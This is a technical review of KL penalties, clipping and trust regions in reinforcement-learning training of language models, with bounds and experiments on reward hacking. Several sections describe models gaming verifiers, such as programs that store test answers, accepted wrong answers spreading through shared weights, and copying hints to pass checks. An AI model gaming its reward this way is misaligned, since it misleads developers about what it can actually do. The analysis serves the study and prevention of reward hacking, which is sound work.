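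Another test supports the explanation that the gradient made the difference. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss captures both parts of the gradient, and this also beat putting k3 in the loss alone. Putting k3 only in the reward made training collapse partly or completely at every coefficient tested, and k1 in the loss made Llama's training unstable at three of the four coefficients. A developer who had tried either of these last two setups could easily have blamed KL penalties in general.

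Equal coefficients don't guarantee equally strong penalties, so some of the improvement may have come from a difference in strength. Lower coefficients still gave higher accuracy with k1 in the reward, which corrects the gradient. Errors in the gradient therefore explain part of the harm, but a strong penalty reduces accuracy even when the code computes it correctly.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a corrected method could beat DAPO, which has no penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 14,000 math problems and tested it on AIME, a competition with 30 questions a year. They averaged accuracy over 32 attempts per question. The table gives accuracy at step 400, followed by the best accuracy during training. The two corrected methods use a REINFORCE-style loss, which treats the reward and penalty as a fixed weight on each sample's log probability.

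| Method | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5, best 44.0 | 33.5, best 40.6 |
| DAPO | 54.4, best 57.4 | 44.7, best 47.4 |
| Corrected, ordinary KL | 57.1, best 57.8 | 50.7, best 52.1 |
| Corrected, forward KL | 59.1, best 59.6 | 48.3, best 50.3 |

Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) report an improvement of up to 6 points over DAPO. That matches the difference on AIME 2025 at step 400 for the version with ordinary KL, and amounts to about two questions. When the best scores are compared instead, the same version leads by 4.7 points on AIME 2025 and 0.4 on AIME 2024.

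The result shows that a recipe with a KL penalty can compete with a strong recipe without one. It doesn't show how much the correction itself helped, because the new method also changed how it limits importance weights and periodically updated its reference model. Because of those updates, the penalty doesn't hold the policy near the starting model. The form of the loss also mattered a great deal. Another version with ordinary KL had the same intended gradient but a different loss, and it scored only 45.4% on AIME 2024 at step 400, 9 points below DAPO.

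These findings also make TMax's ablation harder to interpret. Its training used responses up to four steps old, and Liu and colleagues say that code that puts the penalty in the loss commonly omits the importance weight. If TMax's penalty had this error, a corrected one might have prevented collapses with less loss of reward.

### A rule-based reward can still be wrong

The argument that verifiers make the penalty unnecessary relies on the reward being both rule-based and correct. A program computes a rule-based reward from fixed rules, so the reward doesn't become less accurate when a response looks unlike the training data. A correct reward gives credit only to responses that do the task. Comparing a final number with a reliable answer key comes close to meeting both conditions. A test suite is always rule-based, but it is correct only if its tests catch every kind of faulty program.

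Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. For a list with an even number of entries, the median is the average of the two middle values. If the test suite contains only lists with an odd number of entries, it accepts three kinds of program:

- correct programs, which the starting model writes 20% of the time;
- programs that return one of the two middle values for even lists, which it writes 10% of the time;
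- programs that recognize the test lists and return stored answers, which it writes 0.01% of the time.

With a very small β, the optimal policy writes only accepted programs, in the same relative proportions as before. About 67% of its programs are correct, 33% mishandle even lists, and 0.03% use stored answers. Accuracy as measured by the test suite rises from 30% to 100%, but true accuracy rises from 20% to 67%.

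In this example, the measured reward overstates the improvement, but the true reward never falls. A learned reward model can keep giving higher scores to increasingly strange text, which draws the policy toward the model's worst mistakes. The argument for dropping the penalty is at least right that a pass-or-fail test avoids this problem, because it gives a stored answer no more reward than a correct program.

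The risk of cheating is greater on harder tasks. If the model writes a correct program only 0.001% of the time but still stores the answers 0.01% of the time, ten out of eleven accepted programs use stored answers, so training mostly reinforces cheating. Because the same network handles every task, the cheating could spread to problems that the model used to solve without it, which would lower the true reward on those problems.

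A language model can also write the tests. Gemini 3 Pro wrote TMax's tasks and their tests, and Ivison and colleagues deliberately skipped the expensive step of validating them. Instead, they relied on training to discard tasks that no sampled response solved. This removes tests that are impossible to pass, but not tests that a model can pass without solving the task.

One type of test in TMax runs the model's program on random inputs and compares its output with a reference program's. A program that is wrong on one input in 1,000 would pass 100 comparisons about 90% of the time. More inputs would catch more of these errors, but a program that fails only on a rare special case could still pass thousands of comparisons.

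## What still limits drift when the coefficient is zero?

With a KL coefficient of zero, the training objective doesn't penalize distance from the starting model. Developers still limit how far one update can move the model from the sampling policy, the copy that generated the training responses. These limits slow drift from the starting model but don't cap it. The total drift depends mainly on the number and size of the updates and on which rewarded responses the model already produces.

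### Small permitted steps add up

PPO and GRPO limit each update by clipping. For every token, they compute the importance weight w = π/π_old. A token in an above-average response stops contributing to the gradient once w exceeds an upper limit, and a token in a below-average response stops contributing once w falls below a lower limit. *GLM-5* (2026) gives a lower limit of 0.8 and an upper limit of 1.28 for its reasoning stage.

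Suppose a single token decides whether a response shows some behavior, and the starting model chooses that token once in a million responses. If every update multiplies the token's probability by 1.28, every response shows the behavior after 56 updates. The KL divergence between consecutive policies never exceeds 0.25 nats, and the 56 divergences sum to only 0.43 nats, yet the final policy is 13.8 nats from the starting model. Total drift can therefore be large even when the logged KL is tiny at every update. Most tokens' probabilities change much less than this per update, but runs often last for hundreds or thousands of updates.

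Clipping is also weaker than its limits suggest. It removes a token's own gradient after the ratio has crossed the limit, but it doesn't pull the token back. Updates to other tokens can still push it further because they all share the same weights. If each batch is used for only one update, every ratio equals 1 when the gradient is computed, so clipping never acts. GLM-5's developers trained this way in their reasoning stage. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical paper on verifiers that make mistakes, concludes that clipping also stays inactive at sufficiently small learning rates and has almost no effect on the path of training.

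### Why long tool-using runs changed the priority

The generation and training software can assign slightly different probabilities even with the same weights, as in TMax's training. The weights also differ if training continues while the model is still writing responses.

Training agents makes the difference between the weights that generate responses and the weights being trained much larger, because some tasks take far longer than others. If every update waited for the slowest task, much of the hardware would sit idle. GLM-5's developers therefore generated responses continuously on separate hardware and sent it new weights at intervals, so one long response could contain tokens from several versions of the model. They also had to record the exact tokens the model produced, because converting its text back into tokens can split words differently, and training would then reward or punish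 tokens the model never produced.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why length matters. They measure the gap between the two policies at each token by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true improvement from an update is at least the improvement estimated from the old samples minus

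2 · T · (T − 1) · D²,

where T is the number of tokens and D is the largest total variation at any token. With D = 0.001, the subtracted term is 0.08 for a 200-token answer and about 200 for a 10,000-token one. Since the reward can't change by more than 1, the second figure guarantees nothing. Qi and colleagues also derive a bound that grows only in proportion to length, but it would still subtract 40 if the average gap were 0.001.

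Experience with agents supports the same conclusion. Ivison and colleagues found that instability in TMax's training increased after 10 turns and didn't appear in pilot runs with fewer than 5. With less noise from the machines running the tasks, a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps could train smoothly to 1,000. Lambert concludes that developers training agents now have to prevent drift from the sampling policy rather than drift from the starting model.

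*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) supports only part of that conclusion. It trained agents on tasks of up to 50 turns, with a KL coefficient of 0.0001 toward a fixed starting model. When the policy learned from slightly stale responses instead of fresh ones, its test score fell from 79.5 to 62.1, even though clipping affected fewer than 0.1% of tokens at the final checkpoint. But removing the KL penalty made the variety of the policy's outputs collapse, and the gradient norm rose to 47,000, four orders of magnitude above every run that kept the penalty.

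The paper doesn't state a level of statistical confidence for these differences, but they are a reason to doubt that controlling drift from the sampling policy always makes a reference penalty unnecessary. One possible explanation is that even a very weak pull toward the reference model adds up when it points the same way at every update.

### Masking tokens and responses

Several recipes now exclude tokens or whole responses from the gradient when the two policies disagree too much. The simplest, IcePop, comes from *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T. The training and generation software can assign different probabilities to a token even with the same weights, and IcePop drops the token if the ratio of those probabilities falls outside a fixed range. Ring-1T's developers tested a range of 0.5 to 5, and GLM-5's developers narrowed it to 0.5 to 2.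 With ordinary GRPO, Ring-1T's gradients and the mismatch between the two programs tended to grow rapidly, and IcePop largely stopped this. Because IcePop compares a model with itself, it doesn't limit how much the model learns.

When training agents, GLM-5's developers compared the current policy directly with the probabilities recorded during generation, which limits learning from any one batch. They masked every token whose probability ratio fell outside a permitted interval. This is stricter than clipping, which still allows updates that move a token's probability back toward the sampling policy. They also discarded responses whose oldest tokens came from a model version too far behind the current one. Kimi K2.5's log-ratio interval works in much the same way as the token mask.

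*DeepSeek-V3.2* masks an entire response when its advantage is negative and the average of ln(π_old/π) over its tokens exceeds a threshold. It keeps responses whose advantage isn't negative, however stale they are. DeepSeek reasons that a model benefits from learning from its own mistakes, but that mistakes it has become much less likely to make can mislead it.

### Trust regions based on probability

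A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the sampling policy that the sampled responses are still a reliable guide to improvement. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*, classify ordinary ratio clipping as a method that doesn't enforce a trust region. Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tokens. The first rises from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01, and clipping blocks the change because the ratio is 100, even though only about 1% of the probability has moved. The second falls from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves 19% of the probability, but its ratio of 0.81 is within a lower clipping limit of 0.8, so the change is allowed.

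Their alternative, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), blocks updates that would move a token's probability further from its old value once the divergence at that position exceeds a threshold. The version used for TMax estimates the divergence as |π − π_old| for the sampled token and sets the threshold at 0.1. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes the change as replacing a limit on relative shifts in probability with one on absolute shifts, which lets the probabilities of rare and often exploratory tokens change more.

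Rare tokens also include the first steps of unusual hacks. Under a limit of 0.1, the one-in-a-million behavior in the earlier example could become universal in 10 updates instead of 56. DPPO's limit is designed to keep training stable, and even if it does that well, it can protect less against rare behavior than the clipping it replaces.

The evidence that DPPO improves stability is fairly good. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should eventually have reached 100% accuracy on them. DPPO came close. Methods without a trust region collapsed despite low learning rates. A method that measured its trust region from probabilities recomputed by the training software, instead of those recorded during generation, also collapsed.

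At most 0.5% of updates caused the collapse. Qi and colleagues stabilized training by blocking only the updates that had cut a token's probability by at least 0.5 in a below-average response. When they raised the threshold to 0.8, training still collapsed.

Wu and colleagues propose a simpler change that limits Schulman's k3 estimate at each token. This is equivalent to clipping the probability ratio with a higher upper limit. If the lower limit is 0.8, the upper limit becomes about 1.23 instead of 1.2. All of these methods measure drift from a recent policy, so the measured distance resets to zero whenever the model generates new responses.

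### Does reinforcement learning stay close to its starting point by itself?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning stays relatively close to the starting model even without a penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on math, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robotics model on picking up a can. Across dozens of runs with different settings, some used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL term, and others used supervised training on example answers. They then tested the trained models on unrelated benchmarks to measure forgetting.

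At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had forgotten much less. Forgetting depended on the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic function of KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting for the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment, where training could run to completion. These figures use forward KL, which averages over the starting model's responses. Reverse KL, the direction used in the usual penalty, explained 93% in the image experiment.

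Shenfeld and colleagues then tested why the GRPO models drifted less. Training only on the model's own correct answers, without punishing wrong ones, gave results similar to GRPO. An offline method that did punish wrong answers gave results similar to supervised training. The GRPO models therefore drifted less because they learned from their own samples. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and finds that KL regularization doesn't explain the difference. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when the model regenerated the training answers at every pass through the data.

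Training a model on its own responses can directly reinforce only behavior that appears in those responses. TMax's standard run trained on 256 responses per update for 500 updates, or 128,000 responses. A behavior that occurs once in a million responses would have a 12% chance of appearing among them, unless training made it more common as a side effect. This restrains very rare behavior regardless of the KL coefficient.

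### Does closeness help when the easiest reward is a hack?

Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting, not reward hacking, but their theory also has an implication for hacks. Among policies that always earn the reward, the one closest in KL to the starting model keeps that model's rewarded responses, including any hacks, in their original proportions. They extend this result to policy-gradient training under simplifying assumptions. One of these, about the set of possible policies, doesn't generally hold for neural networks.

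The theorem defines success as earning the reward, so a hack that passes the verifier counts as success. Suppose the starting model solves a task honestly in 1% of its responses and hacks the verifier in 4%. The closest policy that always earns the reward is 3.0 nats from the starting model, and 80% of its responses are hacks. The closest policy that always solves the task honestly is 4.6 nats away. The tendency to stay close therefore favors the hack in this case, and it protects only against hacks that are rare compared with honest solutions.

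Plain gradient ascent can favor the common hack even more strongly. Consider a toy model with three possible responses (an honest solution, a hack and a failure), each with its own adjustable score. Training raises the scores of both rewarded responses, but the hack's score rises faster because the model samples it more often. If honest solutions again start at 1% of responses and hacks at 4%, then by the time 99% of responses earn the reward, about 98% are hacks and less than 1% are honest solutions.

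In this toy model, any positive KL coefficient, however small, gives an optimum that keeps the original four-to-one ratio, whereas with a coefficient of zero the result depends on the path training takes. In a real run, a very small coefficient might restore that ratio too slowly to matter, and even if the ratio were fully restored, hacks would still be in the majority.

### How resets weaken a penalty that is still there

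ProRL keeps its KL coefficient above zero, but resetting the reference removes any fixed limit on total drift. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the original version of this method reset the policy when the reward stagnated, to stop the KL term from dominating the objective.

The paper gives the same equivalence that holds for Kimi's moving reference, in which i completed rounds at coefficient β have the same optimum as one round at β/i. For example, ten rounds at a coefficient of 0.01 have the same optimum as one round at 0.001.

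Resetting the reference can affect the divergence more than it affects the coefficient. If rewards follow a bell curve, i rounds produce i² times the divergence of one round. For example, if the logged divergence climbs to 5 nats before each of eight resets, the policy could end up 320 nats from where it started. With a pass-or-fail reward, the divergence at the optimum levels off once nearly every response passes.

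The equivalence holds only at the optimum. The paper attributes the advantage of resets over a lower coefficient to how they change the course of training. It also finds that it helps to keep training past the point where the reward stops rising before doing each reset.

### Where do runs without a penalty end up?

A pass-or-fail reward naturally limits drift once the model passes most tasks. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so a group in which every response passes provides no gradient. If a model passes 99% of the time, 72% of groups of 32 responses will contain only passes. Some recipes remove this limit. TMax's training code discards uniform groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full, so the updates stay large as long as the model still fails some of the tasks. On one easier set of tasks, it was generating seven times the minimum number of responses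 by the end of training.

Without a KL penalty, the learning rate and the number of updates limit how far the model drifts. TMax used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for 500 updates. Its optimizer typically changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, so a weight could move by roughly 0.0005 over the run. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write code for graphics processors, also limited the size of updates, by tightening the cap on the gradient's norm. The developers did this because a KL coefficient of 0.001 had made the reward level off, and the tighter cap was enough to keep training stable.

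Limiting how much the weights change only loosely limits how much behavior changes. In Shenfeld and colleagues' image experiment, measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, far less than KL did. Small weight changes sometimes caused forgetting, and large ones sometimes didn't.

The public OLMo-2-7B run is the clearest direct record of divergence with a coefficient of zero, but Lambert gives no value in nats. The natural brake may explain why its KL stopped climbing, though the curve alone can't confirm it. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured divergence in runs without a penalty and found it was smaller than in supervised training at the same accuracy, though it may not have been small by RLHF standards. Gao and colleagues recorded their PPO runs without a penalty in much more detail, but those runs optimized a learned reward model.

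Benchmark scores can't replace a measurement of divergence, because a change in success rate only sets a minimum for it. Two policies must differ at least as much as their success rates do. TMax's 9-billion-parameter model, trained without a KL penalty, rose from 49.4% to 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of command-line tasks. That improvement requires an average divergence of at least 0.05 nats per task, but the actual divergence could be hundreds of times larger and produce the same score.

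## What does theory guarantee at the coefficients actually used?

At the KL coefficients published for reasoning models, theory guarantees almost nothing about reward hacking. With a coefficient of 0.04 or 0.001, a hack that the reference policy produces one time in a million can become the trained policy's normal behavior. Most of the divergences reported for RLHF are also too large for the standard bounds to rule anything out. If the reward is pass-or-fail, the optimal policy under the penalty has exactly the same ratio of wrong answers that pass to correct answers as the reference policy. Real training doesn't preserve this ratio, because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt.

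Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. They prove that if a set of policies includes a region in which every policy can shift slightly in any direction, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or score them all the same. The policies within a KL budget appear to include such a region however small the budget is, so a budget alone can't make a flawed proxy unhackable. But Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from a guarantee of hacking, which leaves open how much hacking a given budget or coefficient allows in practice.

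### What does a KL budget rule out?

Sort all responses into those that show some behavior and those that don't. Suppose the behavior has probability p under the reference policy and q under the trained policy. Ignoring the differences within each group can only lower the divergence, so a policy with a total divergence of K nats satisfies

K ≥ q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Two bounds follow from this inequality. The more general one comes from subtracting 2(q − p)² from the right-hand side. The result is zero at q = p, and so is its slope there. Its second derivative, 1/(q(1 − q)) − 4, is never negative, so the result never falls below zero. Hence K ≥ 2(q − p)², or

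|q − p| ≤ √(K/2).

This is Pinsker's inequality. If the behavior is passing the verifier's check, the inequality limits how far the pass rate can move. The same limit applies to the average of any reward between 0 and 1, because that average equals the probability of scoring above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A divergence of half a nat limits the change to 0.5. At 2 nats the limit reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, so the bound rules nothing out from that point on.

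A tighter bound is available for behavior that the reference rarely shows. The right-hand side of the first inequality also equals

q · ln(1/p) + (1 − q) · ln(1/(1 − p)) − H(q),

where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The middle term is never negative and H(q) is at most ln 2, so

q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

The table applies both bounds to several budgets.

| KL budget (nats) | Largest change in average reward | Largest share of responses, hack at one in a million | Largest share of responses, hack at one in a hundred |
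|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 2 | no limit | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| 5 | no limit | 0.41 | no limit |
| 10 | no limit | 0.77 | no limit |
| 14 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The policies in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* ended at 14 and 18 nats, so neither bound limits them. Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments used targets of 6 and 10 nats, which allow a one-in-a-million behavior in up to 48% and 77% of responses, respectively. These are worst cases, in which a policy uses all of its allowed divergence on the hack, so real policies will usually hack far less.

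A model can hack its reward occasionally while diverging very little from the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) approximates the divergence needed to raise a rare behavior from probability p to probability α as α · ln(α/p). By this estimate, raising a one-in-a-million hack to 1% of responses takes about 0.09 nats. A developer who would be alarmed by a 1% rate of cheating therefore can't rely on any of the budgets in the table to prevent it.

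Averaging the divergence over prompts can also hide hacking on a few of them. If a policy always uses the one-in-a-million hack on 5% of prompts and matches the reference on the rest, its average divergence is only 0.7 nats.

### What does a coefficient limit?

A coefficient sets the price of divergence, so the budget it implies depends on how much reward there is to gain. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a limit for idealized training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Such training never lowers its objective, which is the pass rate minus β times the divergence. It starts at the reference policy, where the divergence is zero, so at any later time

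K ≤ (pass rate now − initial pass rate) / β ≤ (1 − initial pass rate) / β.

For a model that starts with a pass rate of 30%, the limit is 17.5 nats at β = 0.04 and 700 nats at β = 0.001. Both are too large for the bounds to restrict a one-in-a-million hack. The limit restricts such a hack only if the starting pass rate is above about 48% at β = 0.04, or above 98.7% at β = 0.001.

Even this limit doesn't strictly apply to real runs, because their steps are finite and noisy, and because GRPO's usual penalty doesn't follow the gradient of the KL divergence it is meant to control.

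### The price of a rare hack

We can also judge a coefficient β by comparing the penalty for a hack with the reward for it. A policy that always uses a hack with reference probability p diverges from the reference by ln(1/p) nats, so the penalty is β · ln(1/p). For a one-in-a-million hack, the penalty is 13.8β. If passing earns a reward of 1, the penalty reduces it by 0.55 at β = 0.04 and by 0.014 at β = 0.001.

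A β of 0.04 is too small to prevent the hack when there is no other way to pass. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of an accepted response by exp(1/β), here about 72 billion, so a hack that starts as one in a million responses becomes all but one in every 72,000. Limiting it to half of responses would require a β of 0.072, and limiting it to 1% would require 0.11. At 0.001, the penalty cancels the reward only for a response with a reference probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

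GRPO weakens the penalty further by dividing each reward by the standard deviation of its group. A pass-or-fail reward with a pass rate of m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)), which is never more than 0.5, so the division at least doubles the value of a pass relative to the penalty. At a 50% pass rate, the penalty of 0.55 is equivalent to 0.28 in the original units. At a 1% pass rate, it is equivalent to 0.055.

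The effect is largest when a hack first appears on a hard task. If one response in a group of 64 passes by hacking and the other 63 fail, the hack's advantage is 7.9. The penalty on it is close to zero at that point and grows only as the policy makes the hack more common. GRPO's k3 estimator also limits the pull toward the reference model to β on any single token, so if one token determines whether a response hacks, the pull never gets near 13.8β.

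These figures are for the case where hacking is the only way to pass. When the reference policy also produces correct answers, the coefficient has much less effect on how often the trained policy hacks.

### The optimum keeps the reference's mix of right and wrong

With a pass-or-fail reward, the closed-form optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted response by exp(1/β)/Z. For an accepted error and a correct answer to the same prompt, that factor cancels:

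π*(error) / π*(correct) = π_ref(error) / π_ref(correct).

This holds for every β above zero. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe training at this optimum as a filter that changes how often the policy passes but not the mix of responses that pass. In the earlier example of median programs, the reference is correct 20% of the time and makes its common error, which is accepted, 10% of the time, so a third of the accepted programs are wrong at every such β. At β = 1, the optimal policy is correct 36% of the time and makes the accepted error 18% of the time.

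Lowering the coefficient therefore produces more accepted errors in total, but almost all of the increase occurs at coefficients far larger than those in use. In this example, the optimal policy at β = 0.04 already fails the check in only about three responses per 100 billion, so reducing β to 0.001 has no measurable effect. The optimum differs noticeably between these two coefficients only if accepted responses make up around one in 10 billion or fewer of the reference's responses.

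The proof fails at β = 0 because every policy that gives only accepted responses then scores 1, whatever its mix of correct answers and errors. The mix a run ends with depends on the path training takes.

The result applies to each prompt separately, so hacking statistics pooled over many prompts can wrongly suggest that training taught the model to cheat. Suppose the reference answers an easy prompt correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, with an accepted error 1% of the time on each. Accepted errors then make up 2% of its accepted responses. At the optimum with a small β, the policy almost always passes both prompts, so they count equally and the pooled share rises to 26%, even though the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers hasn't changed on either prompt. Li and colleagues calculate that this effect alone would have raised the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points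 in their experiment.

### Why do shared weights change the ratio?

The closed-form optimum assumes that the response distribution for each prompt can be adjusted independently. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes a response more probable on one prompt can also change its probability on others. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes the same limitation in its own per-prompt solutions, which a real model can only approximate.

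Suppose a model sometimes answers "77" to any multiplication question, and the verifier wrongly accepts that answer for one question out of 64. On the other 63, "77" fails and scores below average, so training makes it less probable on all 64 questions, including the one where it passes. If the verifier instead accepts "77" for all 64, every update that involves it makes it more probable.

Li and colleagues tested this with a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. It had about 100,000 parameters and answered the 64 multiplication questions that use the digits 2 to 9, choosing among 100 two-digit strings. The verifier always accepted the correct answer and one wrong string for each question, and only the number of questions that shared a wrong string varied. Before reinforcement learning, the model was correct 44% of the time, and of the answers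 the verifier accepted, about 13% were wrong.

After 400 training steps without a KL penalty, that share averaged 2.5% when each question had its own wrong string and 16% when all 64 questions had the same one. Accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. The rise to 16% isn't reliable on its own, because the ten runs ended anywhere from 2% to 56% and their median was below the starting share. The table lists the percentage-point change in the share of accepted errors, which rose much more clearly under other training settings.

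| Training method | Each question has its own wrong string | All questions share one wrong string |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO, groups of 8, with division by the standard deviation | −10.3 | +66.3 |
| Plain gradient descent | −7.7 | +86.7 |

With plain gradient descent and a shared wrong string, the model ended up giving that string every time, and its accuracy fell to zero.

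To check that shared weights were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the same trained network. The effect of sharing a wrong string then nearly disappeared. When all questions had the same wrong string, the copies' share of accepted errors fell by 9 points and their accuracy reached 95.9%.

Their analysis also gives an approximate rule for whether training makes a particular wrong answer more or less likely. The rule weights the probability that the model gives the answer on each prompt by how strongly that prompt's updates affect the others. Training makes the answer more likely if the share of this weighted probability on prompts that accept the answer exceeds the model's current pass rate, and less likely if the share is below it. An answer with a share of 60% would therefore spread while the model passes 40% of the time, then decline once the pass rate exceeds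 60%. The rule covers only one of several ways prompts influence each other. It matched the direction of the full cross-prompt effect for 70% of the individual prompts that Li and colleagues examined.

A KL penalty counteracted the effect of sharing, as the theory predicts, but it lowered accuracy. When each question had its own wrong string, a coefficient of 0.3 brought the change in the share of accepted errors from −10.4 points back to zero, while accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty had restored the reference model's proportions, and the reference model made more errors than the model trained without the penalty. Where training amplifies an error, the same pull toward the reference should help.

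The amount of harm also depended on which verifier errors remained. Li and colleagues took a model with both kinds of wrong string and compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors. Accuracy was 98.7% when they removed the string shared by all questions and 90.9% when they removed the strings specific to single questions. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points.

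An experiment by Moya and colleagues shows how far a language model can depart from its original ratio of correct answers to hacks. They trained a 500-million-parameter Qwen model to replace digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying it was a hack that always passed. The model first learned from examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were hacks and 40% were failures. If the model reproduced that mixture, the KL-regularized optimum would be correct about half the time. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the model passed on 99.4% of test prompts but was correct on only 2.2%.

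Copying the hint worked on every prompt, so Li and colleagues' account predicts that this kind of shared error will grow. They suggest that hacks of real coding environments may also differ in how widely they work, since exploiting a gap in one task's tests helps only on that task, while editing the test file works on all of them. Nobody has measured this for a large model, and their own network is tiny and has errors they planted.

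### When extreme rewards make the penalty useless

The bounds for rewards between 0 and 1 don't apply to a learned reward model, whose scores usually have no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme scores shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose a reward model gives a response from the reference policy a score above t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that raises their frequency to one in a thousand increases average reward by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 0.02 nats. Raising the frequency of scores above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same 10 points with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the probability of exceeding t is e^(−t),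 raising the frequency of scores above 10,000 to one in a thousand would require about 10 nats.

With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can therefore reach any average reward within any KL limit, and the sum Z in the closed-form optimum is infinite at every coefficient. If the high scores come from the reward model's errors, and the true reward isn't heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference has almost the same true reward. Kwa and colleagues call high measured reward with almost no gain in true reward "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist but don't prove that training finds them.

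They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found little sign of them. The scores for ordinary responses roughly followed a bell curve. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in average reward.

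Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the true reward instead grows without limit as β approaches zero, so lowering the coefficient far enough always improves it. That result doesn't fit Gao and colleagues' curves, in which the true reward falls. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that real errors aren't independent of quality, because text that exploits a reward model's mistakes also tends to be bad text.

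A pass-or-fail reward can't be heavy-tailed, so this failure is no reason to keep the penalty in RLVR. It could return when the reward is open-ended, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of an agent rewarded with its trading profit. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but the agent would then have no reason to care about very large gains or losses.

### Would a chi-squared penalty guarantee more?

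Some researchers propose replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a policy does something the reference almost never does:

χ² = E[π/π_ref] − 1, averaged over the policy's own responses.

KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If a hack has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, a policy that always uses it has a KL divergence of 13.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 999,999. A policy that uses it 1% of the time has divergences of about 0.08 and 100.

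Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee based on this divergence. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r on the reference policy's responses, and measure each in units of its standard deviation there. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The developer can estimate everything on the right-hand side except r, and doesn't need to know the new policy's true reward. Suppose r = 0.9 and the proxy reward follows a bell curve, which the KL-regularized optimum shifts upward. A proxy gain of one standard deviation has a χ² of 1.7 and a KL of 0.5 nats, and guarantees a true gain of at least 0.48 standard deviations. A proxy gain of two standard deviations has a χ² of 54 and a KL of 2 nats, and the true reward could fall by as much as 1.3 standard deviations. Beyond about 1.4 nats, the formula no longer guarantees any true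 gain. Every RLHF policy with a reported final divergence was further than that from its reference.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) bounds a learned reward model's error on a new policy's responses by its error on the training data times √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. It argues for a chi-squared penalty because that can directly cancel the growth in error as χ² rises. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and most later work rely on KL instead. KL never exceeds chi-squared and can be small even when chi-squared is large, so a small KL divergence doesn't ensure that this bound is small.

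A chi-squared penalty separates rare hacks from uncommon but useful behavior much better than a KL penalty does. Suppose a developer sets each coefficient so that the penalty for making a 1% behavior universal is 0.5 in reward. The penalty for making a one-in-a-million behavior universal is then 1.5 with KL and about 50 with the square root of chi-squared, which Laidlaw and colleagues use in their objective. But neither penalty depends on whether the behavior is good, so chi-squared would also block a correct solution that the reference model almost never produces, which is a serious drawback for training on hard problems.

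In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, which used a larger reward model as the true reward, the choice of divergence mattered much less than having a penalty. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training with no penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL coefficient raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared coefficient to 16.94. These are medians of five runs, and the KL runs varied by more than the 0.13 difference between the two penalties. However, chi-squared gave good results over a wider range of coefficients, which would help a developer who can't measure the true reward.

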